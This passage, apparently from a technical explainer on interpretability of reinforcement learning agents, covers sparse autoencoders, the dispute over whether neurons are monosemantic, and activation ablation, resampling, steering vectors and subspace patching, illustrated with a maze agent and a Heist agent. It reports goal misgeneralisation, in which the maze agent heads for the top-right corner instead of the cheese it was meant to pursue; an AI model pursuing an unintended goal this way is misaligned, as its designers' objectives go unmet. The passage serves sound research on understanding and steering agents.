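The experimenter normally asks for fewer patterns than there are units, so features in superposition end up merged. The answer also may not be unique. For example, the two units from the previous section were u₁ = 2r + x and u₂ = r + x. The patterns (2, 1) for reward and (1, 1) for location reproduce the four possible states exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are just the original units. Both solutions have zero error, so the method could return either.

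### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more features than the layer has units, and its training favours explanations that use few of them at a time. The experimenter first records the layer's activations a over many episodes. A small network, the encoder, then turns each set of activations into m latents:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · a + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights with one entry per unit, and cᵢ is a constant. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction dᵢ for each active latent:

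â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average over all recorded states of

|a − â|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions dᵢ must have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the latents and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents in each state.

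Both dictionaries in the previous example reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. When every direction has length 1, the latents for the original units sum to 10 over the four states, while those for reward and location sum to about 7.3. The dictionary for reward and location therefore has the lower loss.

The penalty also makes latents too small. If food alone is active with a strength of 1 and λ is 0.1, the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.1z, which is lowest at z = 0.95. An experimenter who uses the latent to measure food will therefore slightly underestimate it.

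### Choosing the number of latents

An SAE with too few latents merges features, and one with too many can learn separate latents for combinations of features. Suppose a layer represents food, spring and empty tank in two units, as directions 120 degrees apart, and an SAE has learned these three directions. If the encoder uses the same directions with no bias terms, a state with food and a spring gives latents of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reconstruction is half the correct strength. The squared error is 0.25 and the sparsity penalty is 0.1, for a total loss of 0.35.

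A fourth latent could have the direction (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the food and spring directions. With suitable constants in the encoder, this latent can be 1 when food and a spring are both in view and 0 when only one of them is, while the food and spring latents are each active only when their object is in view without the other. The error is then 0 and the penalty is still 0.1. If food and springs often appear together, training will tend to produce this fourth latent, even though the agent's layer adds two separate features. A latent for a conjunction is therefore weak evidence that the agent itself uses a conjunction.

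The experimenter can train SAEs of several sizes, from about as many latents as units to many times more, and plot reconstruction error against the average number of active latents. Training each size from several random starting points also helps, because a latent that appears in only one run is more likely to be an accident of training.

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the SAE has kept the information the agent uses. If water accounts for 0.8% of a layer's variance, an SAE can explain 99.2% of the variance and leave water out entirely. To check, the experimenter can replace the layer's activations with the reconstruction while the agent plays, and see whether the agent chooses different actions or collects less reward.

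SAEs suit some task variables better than others. "Food in view" is often absent, so a single latent can represent it with little sparsity penalty. The water level is always present and moves above and below its average. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least two to represent the level, one for a high tank and one for a low tank. It may instead divide the level into several ranges, with a latent for each. Separate latents for "nearly empty" and "nearly full" therefore don't show that the agent tracks two variables.

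### Testing what a latent represents

A latent has no label, so the experimenter usually looks at the states that activate it most and guesses which concept it represents. The guess then needs testing on other episodes, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's active states in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of states containing the concept in which the latent is active.

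Suppose food is in view in 1,000 of 10,000 states, and a spring is also in view in 300 of those 1,000. In the dictionary with four latents, the food latent is active only in the 700 states with food but no spring, so its precision for food is 100% and its recall is 70%. An experimenter who checked only the states that activate it would call it a perfect food detector and miss the other 300 states with food, which activate the combined latent instead. Together, the two latents detect food with 100% precision and recall.

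The experimenter also needs to compare precision with how common the concept is. A precision of 90% is impressive if food is in view in 10% of all states, but not if it is in view in 88%. For variables with many values, such as the water level, the experimenter can fit the same regressions to latents as to single units, which would show whether a latent is purer than the units it came from.

Neither measure shows whether the agent uses the latent, so the experimenter subtracts the latent's contribution, zᵢdᵢ, from the layer's real activations and runs the rest of the network. Replacing the activations with the SAE's full reconstruction would also introduce the SAE's errors. If removing the food latent lowers the probability of a step towards food from 0.9 to 0.6, while removing other latents of the same size lowers it by 0.02, the food latent affects the agent's choice.

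Researchers have trained SAEs on the Heist agent, which learned by reinforcement. Results from action-choosing networks trained in other ways may not apply to such agents. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can learn to solve mazes by predicting the next symbol in written solutions, and a robot's policy can learn by copying recorded demonstrations. Neither method requires the network to predict reward, so these networks may have no value direction to find. Comparing SAE results therefore requires knowing how each network was trained.

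### Random networks, chance findings and copied units

SAEs can also produce latents that look interpretable when the network has random weights, possibly because the inputs already contain many sparse features and a random network preserves much of that structure. For example, a forager's camera image contains a patch of a certain colour whenever food is in view, so a latent can respond to food even if the agent has learned nothing about it.

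Some latents in trained networks clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual scores, averaged over a whole SAE, often fail to distinguish them. As with probes, the control is the untrained network. The experimenter trains a second SAE on it, using the same observations, and looks for latents that only the trained network has.

With thousands of latents, some will match a task variable by chance. If an experimenter tests 2,000 unrelated latents at a threshold of 0.05, about 100 will appear to be related to water. Knockoffs are a way to limit such false discoveries. For each latent, the experimenter generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information about water beyond what the real latents provide. They then fit one model that predicts water from both the real latents and the copies, and compute a score for each pair:

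score = |weight of the real latent| − |weight of its copy|

An irrelevant latent's score against its copy is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative scores shows roughly how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. If 40 latents score above a threshold t and three score below −t, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%.

Making good knockoff copies requires an accurate model of how the latents vary together. The standard method also assumes that states are independent, so taking one state per episode is safer than taking every step. The knockoff test can't show whether a latent's predictive power comes from training. A latent from an untrained network may predict the forager's location because the location is visible in the image, and it would rightly pass the test.

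An SAE can also reconstruct a layer by copying its units. Activations after a ReLU are all non-negative, so an SAE with at least as many latents as units can assign one latent to each unit and reconstruct the layer perfectly. Copying becomes more likely as the sparsity penalty λ shrinks, because active latents then add little to the loss. An SAE that needs 198 latents to describe a typical state with 200 active units has not simplified the representation.

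The experimenter can check whether the dictionary has copied the units by computing, for each latent, the largest cosine between its direction and any single unit's axis. If most of these cosines are close to 1, the dictionary is largely a list of units. That is a failure if individual units mix several features and a sparser dictionary exists, but it is correct if each unit already represents one feature.

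### Whether mixed units are really mixed

In October 2026, a public dispute began over whether units in real networks usually represent one thing. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. He had helped to establish the view he was now rejecting as a co-author of *Zoom In*, which made famous a unit that responds to both cats and cars.

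He now thinks that this unit detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Almost any two images have something in common, so an explanation is more convincing if it also fits images that did not inspire it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the new label does not mean the unit ignores cats and cars.

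Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit gains related meanings as it learns. One unit in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think its meanings were unrelated. Superposition would instead group features because they seldom occur together, whether or not they are related.

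Experimenters could test this in an agent by saving its network throughout training. If a unit responds first to food and later to springs, and the later response develops from something the two share, such as being worth walking to, this would support recursive generalisation. If food and springs have nothing in common except that they seldom appear together, superposition would be a better explanation.

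Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image classifier that contained the unit for cats and cars. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of the original network. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the last layer's units easily interpretable. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Units in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not combine unrelated things. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated features because they have too few units, at least in this classifier.

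For language models, the evidence is less direct. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata looks at "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each unit's activity. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. He says the figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

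In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its units to have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the tools and the definition of "one meaning" matter far more.

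Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also focuses mainly on the definition in his reply. He thinks the essay defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he is also concerned that explaining some of what a unit does would not guarantee a complete picture. A unit with a harmless meaning could still contribute to something harmful when it is active together with another unit.

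Some cases support Cammarata's claim that poor tools can make a unit look mixed. thezvi quotes his account of a unit that responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained words beginning with "pr". But a researcher who keeps searching for a common theme will sometimes find one by chance, so any theme found this way should be tested on new inputs.

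Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests in a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a co-author, so this is not independent confirmation. They wrote a description of each unit they studied, and another model used it to predict whether the unit would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text may have little in common with the passages that activate the unit. A harder test would use similar passages that do not activate it.

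Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers on every pass, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of what the units contributed therefore came from their strongest activations, which were also the easiest to describe. This makes it more reasonable to ignore weak responses, although the error could still rise sharply in rare cases without changing the average much. Most of the units had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

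It also matters whether researchers classify a unit by what activates it or by its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in a Llama language model that is involved in recalling both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the unit makes the model more likely to output "John". Similarly, a unit in an agent might respond to food on the left and lava on the right because both are reasons to step left.

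Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A unit could still contribute one concept in some cases and an unrelated one in others, so this does not mean that 99% of units have only one meaning.

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers and language models, not from reinforcement learning agents that track reward, location and resources. Superposition may be more or less common in such agents. Their tasks often involve fewer concepts, which reduces the need for superposition, but their training data are less varied and more correlated. Even if Cammarata is right about agents too, a unit with the single meaning "supplies" would respond to both food and springs, so an experimenter still could not use it to change the forager's response to food alone.

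## Changing activations to test what they do

The experimenter changes a unit's activity while the network is running and compares the agent's actions with and without the change. This tests how later layers use that activity, which recordings and probes do not show. When a unit represents several variables, it is hard to change the representation of one without disturbing the others.

### What each kind of edit does to a shared unit

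In the earlier example, two units encode reward (r) and location (x) as u₁ = 0.8r + 0.6x and u₂ = −0.6r + 0.8x. Later layers can read r as 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂ and x as 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂. Suppose the forager is halfway along the corridor with food on offer, so r = 1 and x = 0.5, and the experimenter wants to remove the reward information.

| Edit | u₁, u₂ | Reward reading | Location reading |
|---|---|---|---|
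| None | 1.1, −0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set u₁ to zero | 0, −0.2 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Set u₁ to its mean | 0.7, −0.2 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Clamp u₁ at 3 | 3, −0.2 | 2.52 | 1.64 |
| Resample u₁ from the same place without food | 0.3, −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Resample both units from the same place without food | 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Resample both units from the far end without food | 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on a unit at all. It removes everything the unit contributes to every later computation, and here that includes 0.88 of the reward reading and 0.66 of the location reading. If the forager then does badly, it could be missing either variable. Zero can also be an off-distribution activation, for example in a unit that never falls below 5 in normal play.

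Mean ablation replaces a unit's activity with its average over many states, so it tests whether the agent needs the unit's variation. The average is usually within the normal range, but it can still encode the wrong value of a task variable. In the earlier multiplexed code, a unit's activation was ten times the current target's number, plus the water level. If the unit is at 13 in half the states and 33 in the rest, its average is 23, which later layers would decode as target 2. The forager would then head for target 2, even though its target was 1 or 3 in all of those states.

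An ablation with no effect is ambiguous too, because other units may carry the same information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence from language models that normally inactive parts of a network can take over when an earlier part is removed. The removed part then looks unimportant even though the network normally relies on it.

Clamping fixes an activation at a chosen value to test whether the activation can drive behaviour. Experimenters often choose a large value to get a clear effect. Clamping u₁ at 3 raises the reward reading, but it also gives the forager a position of 1.64, which is beyond the end of the corridor at 1. Even when clamping works, it shows what the later layers can do with an activation, which may differ from what they do in normal play.

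Resampling replaces an activation with its value in another state. If the two states differ only in reward, a unit that doesn't depend on reward has the same value in both, so resampling it changes nothing. Any change in behaviour must therefore come from the edited units' response to reward. Ablation is less specific because it also removes any information the units encode about location and water.

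However, resampling can still change the other variables. Resampling only u₁ from the state without food lowers the location reading from 0.5 to 0.02, because later layers compute location from both units and only one has changed. Resampling both units removes the reward and leaves the location at 0.5. If the state without food also has a different location, resampling both units changes both readings.

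A steering vector is the difference between the layer's activity in two matched states, which the experimenter then adds to the activity in other states:

a′ = a + c(a_with − a_without)

Here a is the layer's current activity, a_with and a_without are its activity with and without the thing of interest, such as food, and c sets the strength of the change. For the two units, the difference a_with − a_without is (0.8, −0.6) wherever the forager is in the corridor, so subtracting it (c = −1) removes the encoded reward without changing the encoded location.

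Subtracting a vector computed in one setting from activations in another only works if the mixing is linear. The conjunction unit max(0, r + x − 1) responds to a meal only in the east, so subtracting the vector computed there from the activations after a meal in the west would set the unit to −1, although its output can never be negative. The experimenter can check for this problem by computing the vector in several settings and comparing the results.

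### An agent that learned to go to the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used alternatives to ablation (resampling, clamping and steering vectors) on a single agent, a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. They believed they were the first to locate representations of a goal inside a trained policy network.

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with PPO on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million timesteps. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and its input is a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so an agent could do well by heading for that corner and then looking for the cheese.

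When the cheese is somewhere else, the trained agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still navigates mazes well but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was more likely to do so if the cheese was close to the corner, a short walk from the decision square, or close to the decision square in a straight line.

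The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because only walking distance should matter to an agent that simply collects reward as quickly as possible. But the two distances have a correlation of 0.89, and dropping either one from the regression lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 81.7% without straight-line distance and 81.9% without walking distance. Dropping the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, which makes it the most useful of the three for predicting what the agent will do.

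### Resampling the eleven cheese channels

Mini and colleagues chose a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map, for a total of 32,768 activations. They looked through the maps while moving the cheese and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it. They picked these channels by eye, so a different observer might have chosen a different set.

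To test the channels, they ran the network on one maze and replaced the activations in all 11 with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, replacing the activations changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed, and in 11% when they were the same.

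The difference between these figures is good evidence that the agent uses the cheese location in these channels. Where the agent went also fits this explanation. It usually went to where the cheese from the second maze would have been if that spot was near the top right, but tended to ignore the spot and head for the corner if it was far away, as it often does with real cheese.

The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else, possibly information about walls, since the two mazes had the cheese in the same place but different walls. However, the most likely action is a crude measure. If the agent would go up with probability 0.50 and right with probability 0.49, a tiny disturbance is enough to change the most likely action.

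A second experiment measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 chosen at random from the rest:

| Channels resampled | Same cheese location | Random cheese location |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increases the effect of resampling only for the 11 cheese-tracking channels. But resampling these channels with the cheese in the same place still produces a change of 0.88%, which is 70% of the change with the cheese in a random place and larger than the change from resampling the other channels. On this measure, a substantial part of the 11 channels' effect on behaviour comes from something other than the location of the cheese, as we would expect if the channels are shared.

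Mini and colleagues caution that they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on the agent's actions in general. They also note that the average doesn't show whether the change is spread thinly or concentrated at a few important squares. A maze consists mostly of corridors with only one way forward, where almost no edit will change what the agent does.

The experiment can't identify the other variable because it kept the cheese in place and changed everything else at once. A more precise experiment would use several copies of the same maze, each with only one change, such as a single wall, the agent's position or the location of the cheese. Resampling activations from each copy in turn would show what each of these contributes through the 11 channels.

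### Moving the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues then tried to send the agent to a chosen location by clamping a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5. Each activation in the channel's 16 by 16 map corresponds to a patch of the 25 by 25 game grid, and the agent often went to the patch they had picked, ignoring the real cheese. They chose +5.5 because it worked best among a range of values they tried on one maze, not because the channel produces it in play.

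To measure success, they used the probability that the agent would take each step of the shortest path to a square, averaged geometrically:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

Here πᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i, and t is the number of steps. If the probabilities on a three-step path are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and P is the cube root, 0.71. Taking the root makes P comparable between long and short paths.

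They removed the cheese from the maze and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average P was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. This improvement compounds over a path. If every step had these probabilities, the agent would walk a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% of the time with 11. After a mistake, it could still reach the square by a less direct route.

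The edits worked best for squares close to the path from the agent's starting point to the top-right corner. They raised P at every distance from this path, but P stayed low for squares far from it. The edits therefore influenced where the agent went but didn't remove its tendency to go to the corner.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels. If so, the cheese's location is spread across many channels, some of which probably carry other variables too.

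Some of the shortfall could also come from the edit changing only one activation in each of the 11 channels, while real cheese produces a whole pattern of activity in each. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter could move the cheese in a copy of the maze and resample all 11 channels from it. This would give them exactly the activity that the moved cheese produces, so any remaining shortfall would have to come from the other 117 channels.

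### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues could make the steering vectors without first finding the right channels. To make the cheese vector, they put the agent at the start of a maze, ran the network with and without the cheese, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every square the agent might visit. This greatly reduced the agent's probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square in a test on 100 mazes.

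The result is guaranteed at the starting square, because subtracting the vector from the activity with cheese leaves exactly the activity without cheese. Alex Turner, a co-author of the study, explains in a separate account that the subtraction is no longer exact once the agent has moved. The vector still works elsewhere, which suggests that the cheese affects the layer in much the same way wherever the agent is, so the effects of cheese and agent position combine roughly linearly. This is likely in a convolutional layer, because the activity around the cheese depends mainly on the nearby part of the image.

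The vector seems to represent the presence of cheese near a particular position more than a general desire for cheese. It worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, although in at least one maze the agent behaved differently.

To make the top-right vector, the experimenters opened a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze and subtracted the activity in the original maze from the activity in the modified one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the top right. The formula in the paper's main text reverses the subtraction and leaves the cheese out of the modified maze, but the appendix gives the order described here, and Turner says that the cheese stayed where it was. If the cheese had also been removed, the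 vector would have mixed the effects of the path and the cheese.

Each vector works only when added or only when subtracted, not both. Adding the cheese vector does not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector does not make it avoid the corner. Turner says he doesn't know why.

Both failed edits may have failed because they push the layer further towards a condition that already holds. The cheese is already present when the cheese vector is added, and the path to the extreme corner is already missing when the top-right vector is subtracted. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, 1 − s), where s is 1 with cheese and 0 without. When cheese is present, subtracting the cheese vector lowers s from 1 to 0, which raises the output from 0 to 1. Adding the vector raises s to 2, but the output stays at 0. An experimenter who only added the vector would wrongly conclude that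 it has no influence on behaviour.

Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The two vectors change the same layer and might have interfered with each other, and Mini and colleagues were surprised that they did not. The result is consistent with two nearly perpendicular directions, which may or may not share units. The cosine tests described earlier would show whether they do.

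### Later work on the same agent

Turner tested the top-right vector at different strengths. In one maze, it had a minor effect at half strength and a strong effect at full strength. The agent still behaved mostly sensibly at ten times full strength, but at 20 times it tended to move down or left, away from the corner. A vector from one maze also worked in some others. However, a vector from a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one, so the vector must contain some information about the maze it came from.

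Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the agent, confining the cheese to a single corner square for the first, a 2 by 2 corner region for the second, and so on. Turner applied the cheese vector method to the other versions and found that it worked for every agent that ever went out of its way to get cheese, though the evidence was ambiguous for the 2 by 2 agent, which rarely did. Subtracting the full vector may have been too much for the 14 by 14 agent, which began to avoid the cheese slightly. Turner judged these results from plots of individual mazes, but they still make it unlikely that the method depends on a peculiarity of one network.

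Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the 5 by 5 agent with different tools. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with over 80% probability. To test whether it simply preferred going up, they built a maze where going left brought it closer to its goal, and it went left with 96% probability. With the cheese in the bottom left, it still went right with 69% probability. Their saliency map, which shows the pixels that most affect the output, highlighted the top-right region strongly and the cheese only faintly.

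They also clustered the activations at each place in the image, taken across all the channels of a layer. In the first layer, the clusters matched the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. Each type of corner had exactly four clusters, perhaps because a 3 by 3 filter detects a corner from four positions.

At the layer with channel 55, the clusters were no longer readable. One method put many places into a single cluster and each remaining place into its own. Trim and Grayston suggest that concepts may be blending together at this depth, or that the network may be discarding information it doesn't need or storing information along perpendicular directions.

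Blending would fit the 11% from the resampling experiment, but clustering is a weak test for shared units because a layer in which each unit follows one continuous variable, such as distance to the cheese, would not form neat clusters either. Trim and Grayston also examined only a few mazes. A resampling experiment, or the regressions used earlier on single units, would better show which variables the channels share.

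*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* builds on the maze work and studies the Heist agent. It reports that adding the same value to every activation in a channel can redirect the agent to a different target.

### Replacing activity along one direction

When the variables do not line up with units or channels, the experimenter can resample a direction instead. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_A = v · a_A and p_B = v · a_B be the layer's activity along v in states A and B. To give state B the value from state A along v and leave everything else alone, the experimenter computes

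a′ = a_B + (p_A − p_B)v

This is called subspace patching, and the subspace can also have several directions. For the two units at the start of this section, the reward direction is (0.8, −0.6). When the forager is halfway along the corridor and food is on offer, the activity is (1.1, −0.2) and p_B is 1. State A is the far end without food, where the activity is (0.6, 0.8) and p_A is 0. The patched activity is (0.3, 0.4), which no longer encodes the reward but still encodes a location of 0.5, even though the two states differ in location. This is an advantage over resampling whole units, which would also have changed the encoded location to the far end.

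Patching along a direction is less reliable if the variables' directions are not perpendicular, because the formula uses the same direction to read the activity and to change it. For example, patching along the earlier reward probe with weights (1, −1) would also change the location reading.

### When an edit works through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which patching a direction changes behaviour as intended even though the network never uses that direction in normal operation. This requires a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but does not vary with the concept. A direction halfway between them seems both to vary with the concept and to affect the output.

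Suppose a layer has two units. The first, a₁, is 1 when food is in view and 0 otherwise, but it has no effect on later layers. The second, a₂, would make the forager step towards the food if it were active, but it is always 0 in normal play. Let v be (1, 1)/√2, and suppose we patch the activity along v from a state with food, (1, 0), into a state without, (0, 0). The activity along v is 0.71 in the first state and 0 in the second, so the patched activity is (0.5, 0.5). This activates the second unit, and the forager moves as if it had seen food.

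The experimenter might wrongly conclude that v is how the network represents food. Copying the entire layer from the state with food gives (1, 0), and the forager doesn't move. The information in a₁ normally has no effect on the forager's movement, but the patch copied half of it into a₂.

Comparing the patch with a copy of the whole layer therefore exposes the problem in this example. Another check is to remove the part of v that cannot affect later layers and patch again. Here, that leaves only (0, 1), and both states have the value 0 along it, so the patch does nothing. If v had carried the signal that the forager uses, the effect would have survived.

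The patch sets a₂ to 0.5, which never happens in play, but checking the size of the edit would not reveal this. Patching along one direction never moves the activity further than the natural difference between the two states (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). In the example, the patch moves the activity by 0.71, while the two natural states are 1 apart.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a language model that had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Earlier work had found that one of the model's layers contributed little to this task. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search that layer for a direction that changed the answer when patched. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it, by 8% on the same scale.

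A search of this kind is especially likely to find illusory directions, because it favors any direction that changes the output, no matter how it does so. The layer's shape also matters, because most of its directions are disconnected if the next step uses only a few combinations of its units. For example, if an agent's last shared layer has 512 units and feeds 15 action scores and one value estimate through weighted sums, at least 496 independent directions have no effect on either output. Any of these that varies with food could be the disconnected half of an illusory direction.

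Subspace patching can also work because the patched direction carries the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the same language model and confirmed its role with further experiments. It was in the residual stream, the running total through which a transformer's layers pass information to each other. They argue that patches there are less prone to the illusion, but this argument may not apply to the maze agent, which, as Turner notes, has no residual stream running through the whole network.

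A patch can have a larger effect than copying the whole layer without being illusory. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues confirmed also had a larger effect. Copying the whole layer changes other directions too, and these may partly oppose the one being patched. A larger effect is therefore a warning that calls for further tests.

*Whose Effect Is It?* also reports a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the layer. In the example, a₂ equals half of (a₁ + a₂) minus half of (a₁ − a₂). Food raises both a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ by 1, and their effects on the forager cancel. Described this way, the network has two active representations of food with opposing effects, and the patch changes only one of them.

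Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent but doubt that networks contain so many cancelling pairs. Their results suggest that such a pair exists in nearly every layer of a certain type between two communicating parts of a language model, whether or not the layer contributes to the task.

Which description is better depends on the experimenter's goal. A patch that activates a dormant pathway and reliably makes the forager walk is good enough if the goal is only to steer it. But the same patch gives the wrong answer about which units carry information about food in normal play, and it could make a₂ look like a shared unit when it carries none.

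The same worry applies to the maze experiments, because replacing 11 of 128 channels also changes only part of a layer. However, Mini and colleagues chose the channels because they visibly followed the cheese, not because editing them changed the agent's behaviour. Moving the real cheese, which gives the whole layer natural activity, also redirected the agent more effectively than the edits did, whereas in the language model's illusory case, natural activity across the whole layer did not reproduce the effect. The single activation set to +5.5 is the weakest evidence, because the experimenters tuned its size for the largest effect, and later layers may respond to such a high value in ways they never do during play.

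## An agent that uses the same channels for four targets

The maze agent had only one object to find, while the Heist agent has to find up to four in a fixed order. A researcher trained the Heist agent for a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town and concluded that its network represents all of these objects in the same channels. The thesis is probably by Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the fundraising site Manifund describes a master's degree on the interpretability of reinforcement learning models at the same university, with the same supervisor, Jonathan Shock.

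In a Heist level with all three keys, locked doors force the agent to collect the blue key, then the green one, then the red one, before it can reach the gem. The network has five convolutional layers (the maze agent has 15), followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from all of the previous layer. The author trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps. This small network could not learn the game from the usual fixed set of 200 to 500 levels, so the author generated new levels without limit. The agent then earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

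The study's original question was how the agent chooses between targets. With the doors removed, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but about 93% of the time it went to the blue key first, so it had learned an order as well as a set of objects. In a three-key level, the next target and the number of keys already collected always change together, which makes several of the study's results hard to interpret.

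### Swapping the object at the end of a path

The first experiment used a T-shaped maze, with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. The agent walked through the maze once. At every step, the network processed four versions of the image, with the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem in the same place. Averaging each channel's activity over its whole map gave four traces per channel, one for each object.

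The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels, and the four traces rose and fell together. If the channels were specialised, some would have responded to the blue key and ignored the other objects. The average correlation between traces was 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in a later layer, conv4a. The author concluded that the network encodes the target in how active the channels are, rather than in which ones are active.

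The high correlations are weak evidence for this, because all four traces come from the same walk. A channel that responded only to the agent's position would produce four identical traces, with a correlation of 1, and would carry no information about the object. Suppose each trace is the sum of a part shared by all four, with variance 1, and an independent part that depends on the object, with variance v. The correlation between any two traces is then 1/(1 + v), so a correlation of 0.956 means v is about 0.05, and nearly all the variance in the traces would come from the walk. Computing the correlation across channels at a single step has a similar weakness, because a channel with a high baseline will have high activation for every object.

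The gap between the traces, which a correlation ignores, is the evidence for a code by level. But a gap alone does not show that the agent learned anything, because a red key and a green key have different pixels and would probably produce different activity in an untrained network too. Running the untrained network on the same images would show how much of the gap comes from training. Recording the walk with nothing at the end of the arm and subtracting that trace from the other four would isolate the response to each object. If the four responses had the same shape and differed only in size, the case for a code by level would be much stronger.

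### Adding one number to a whole layer

If a channel's level encodes the target, changing the level should change where the agent goes. The author tested this in a cross-shaped maze without doors. Each of the four arms contained one object, and the objects' positions varied randomly between trials. While the agent played, the author added the same constant to every unit in every channel of one layer, and tried a range of constants.

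| Layer | Constant added | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key in 93% of trials |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem in 12.2% |
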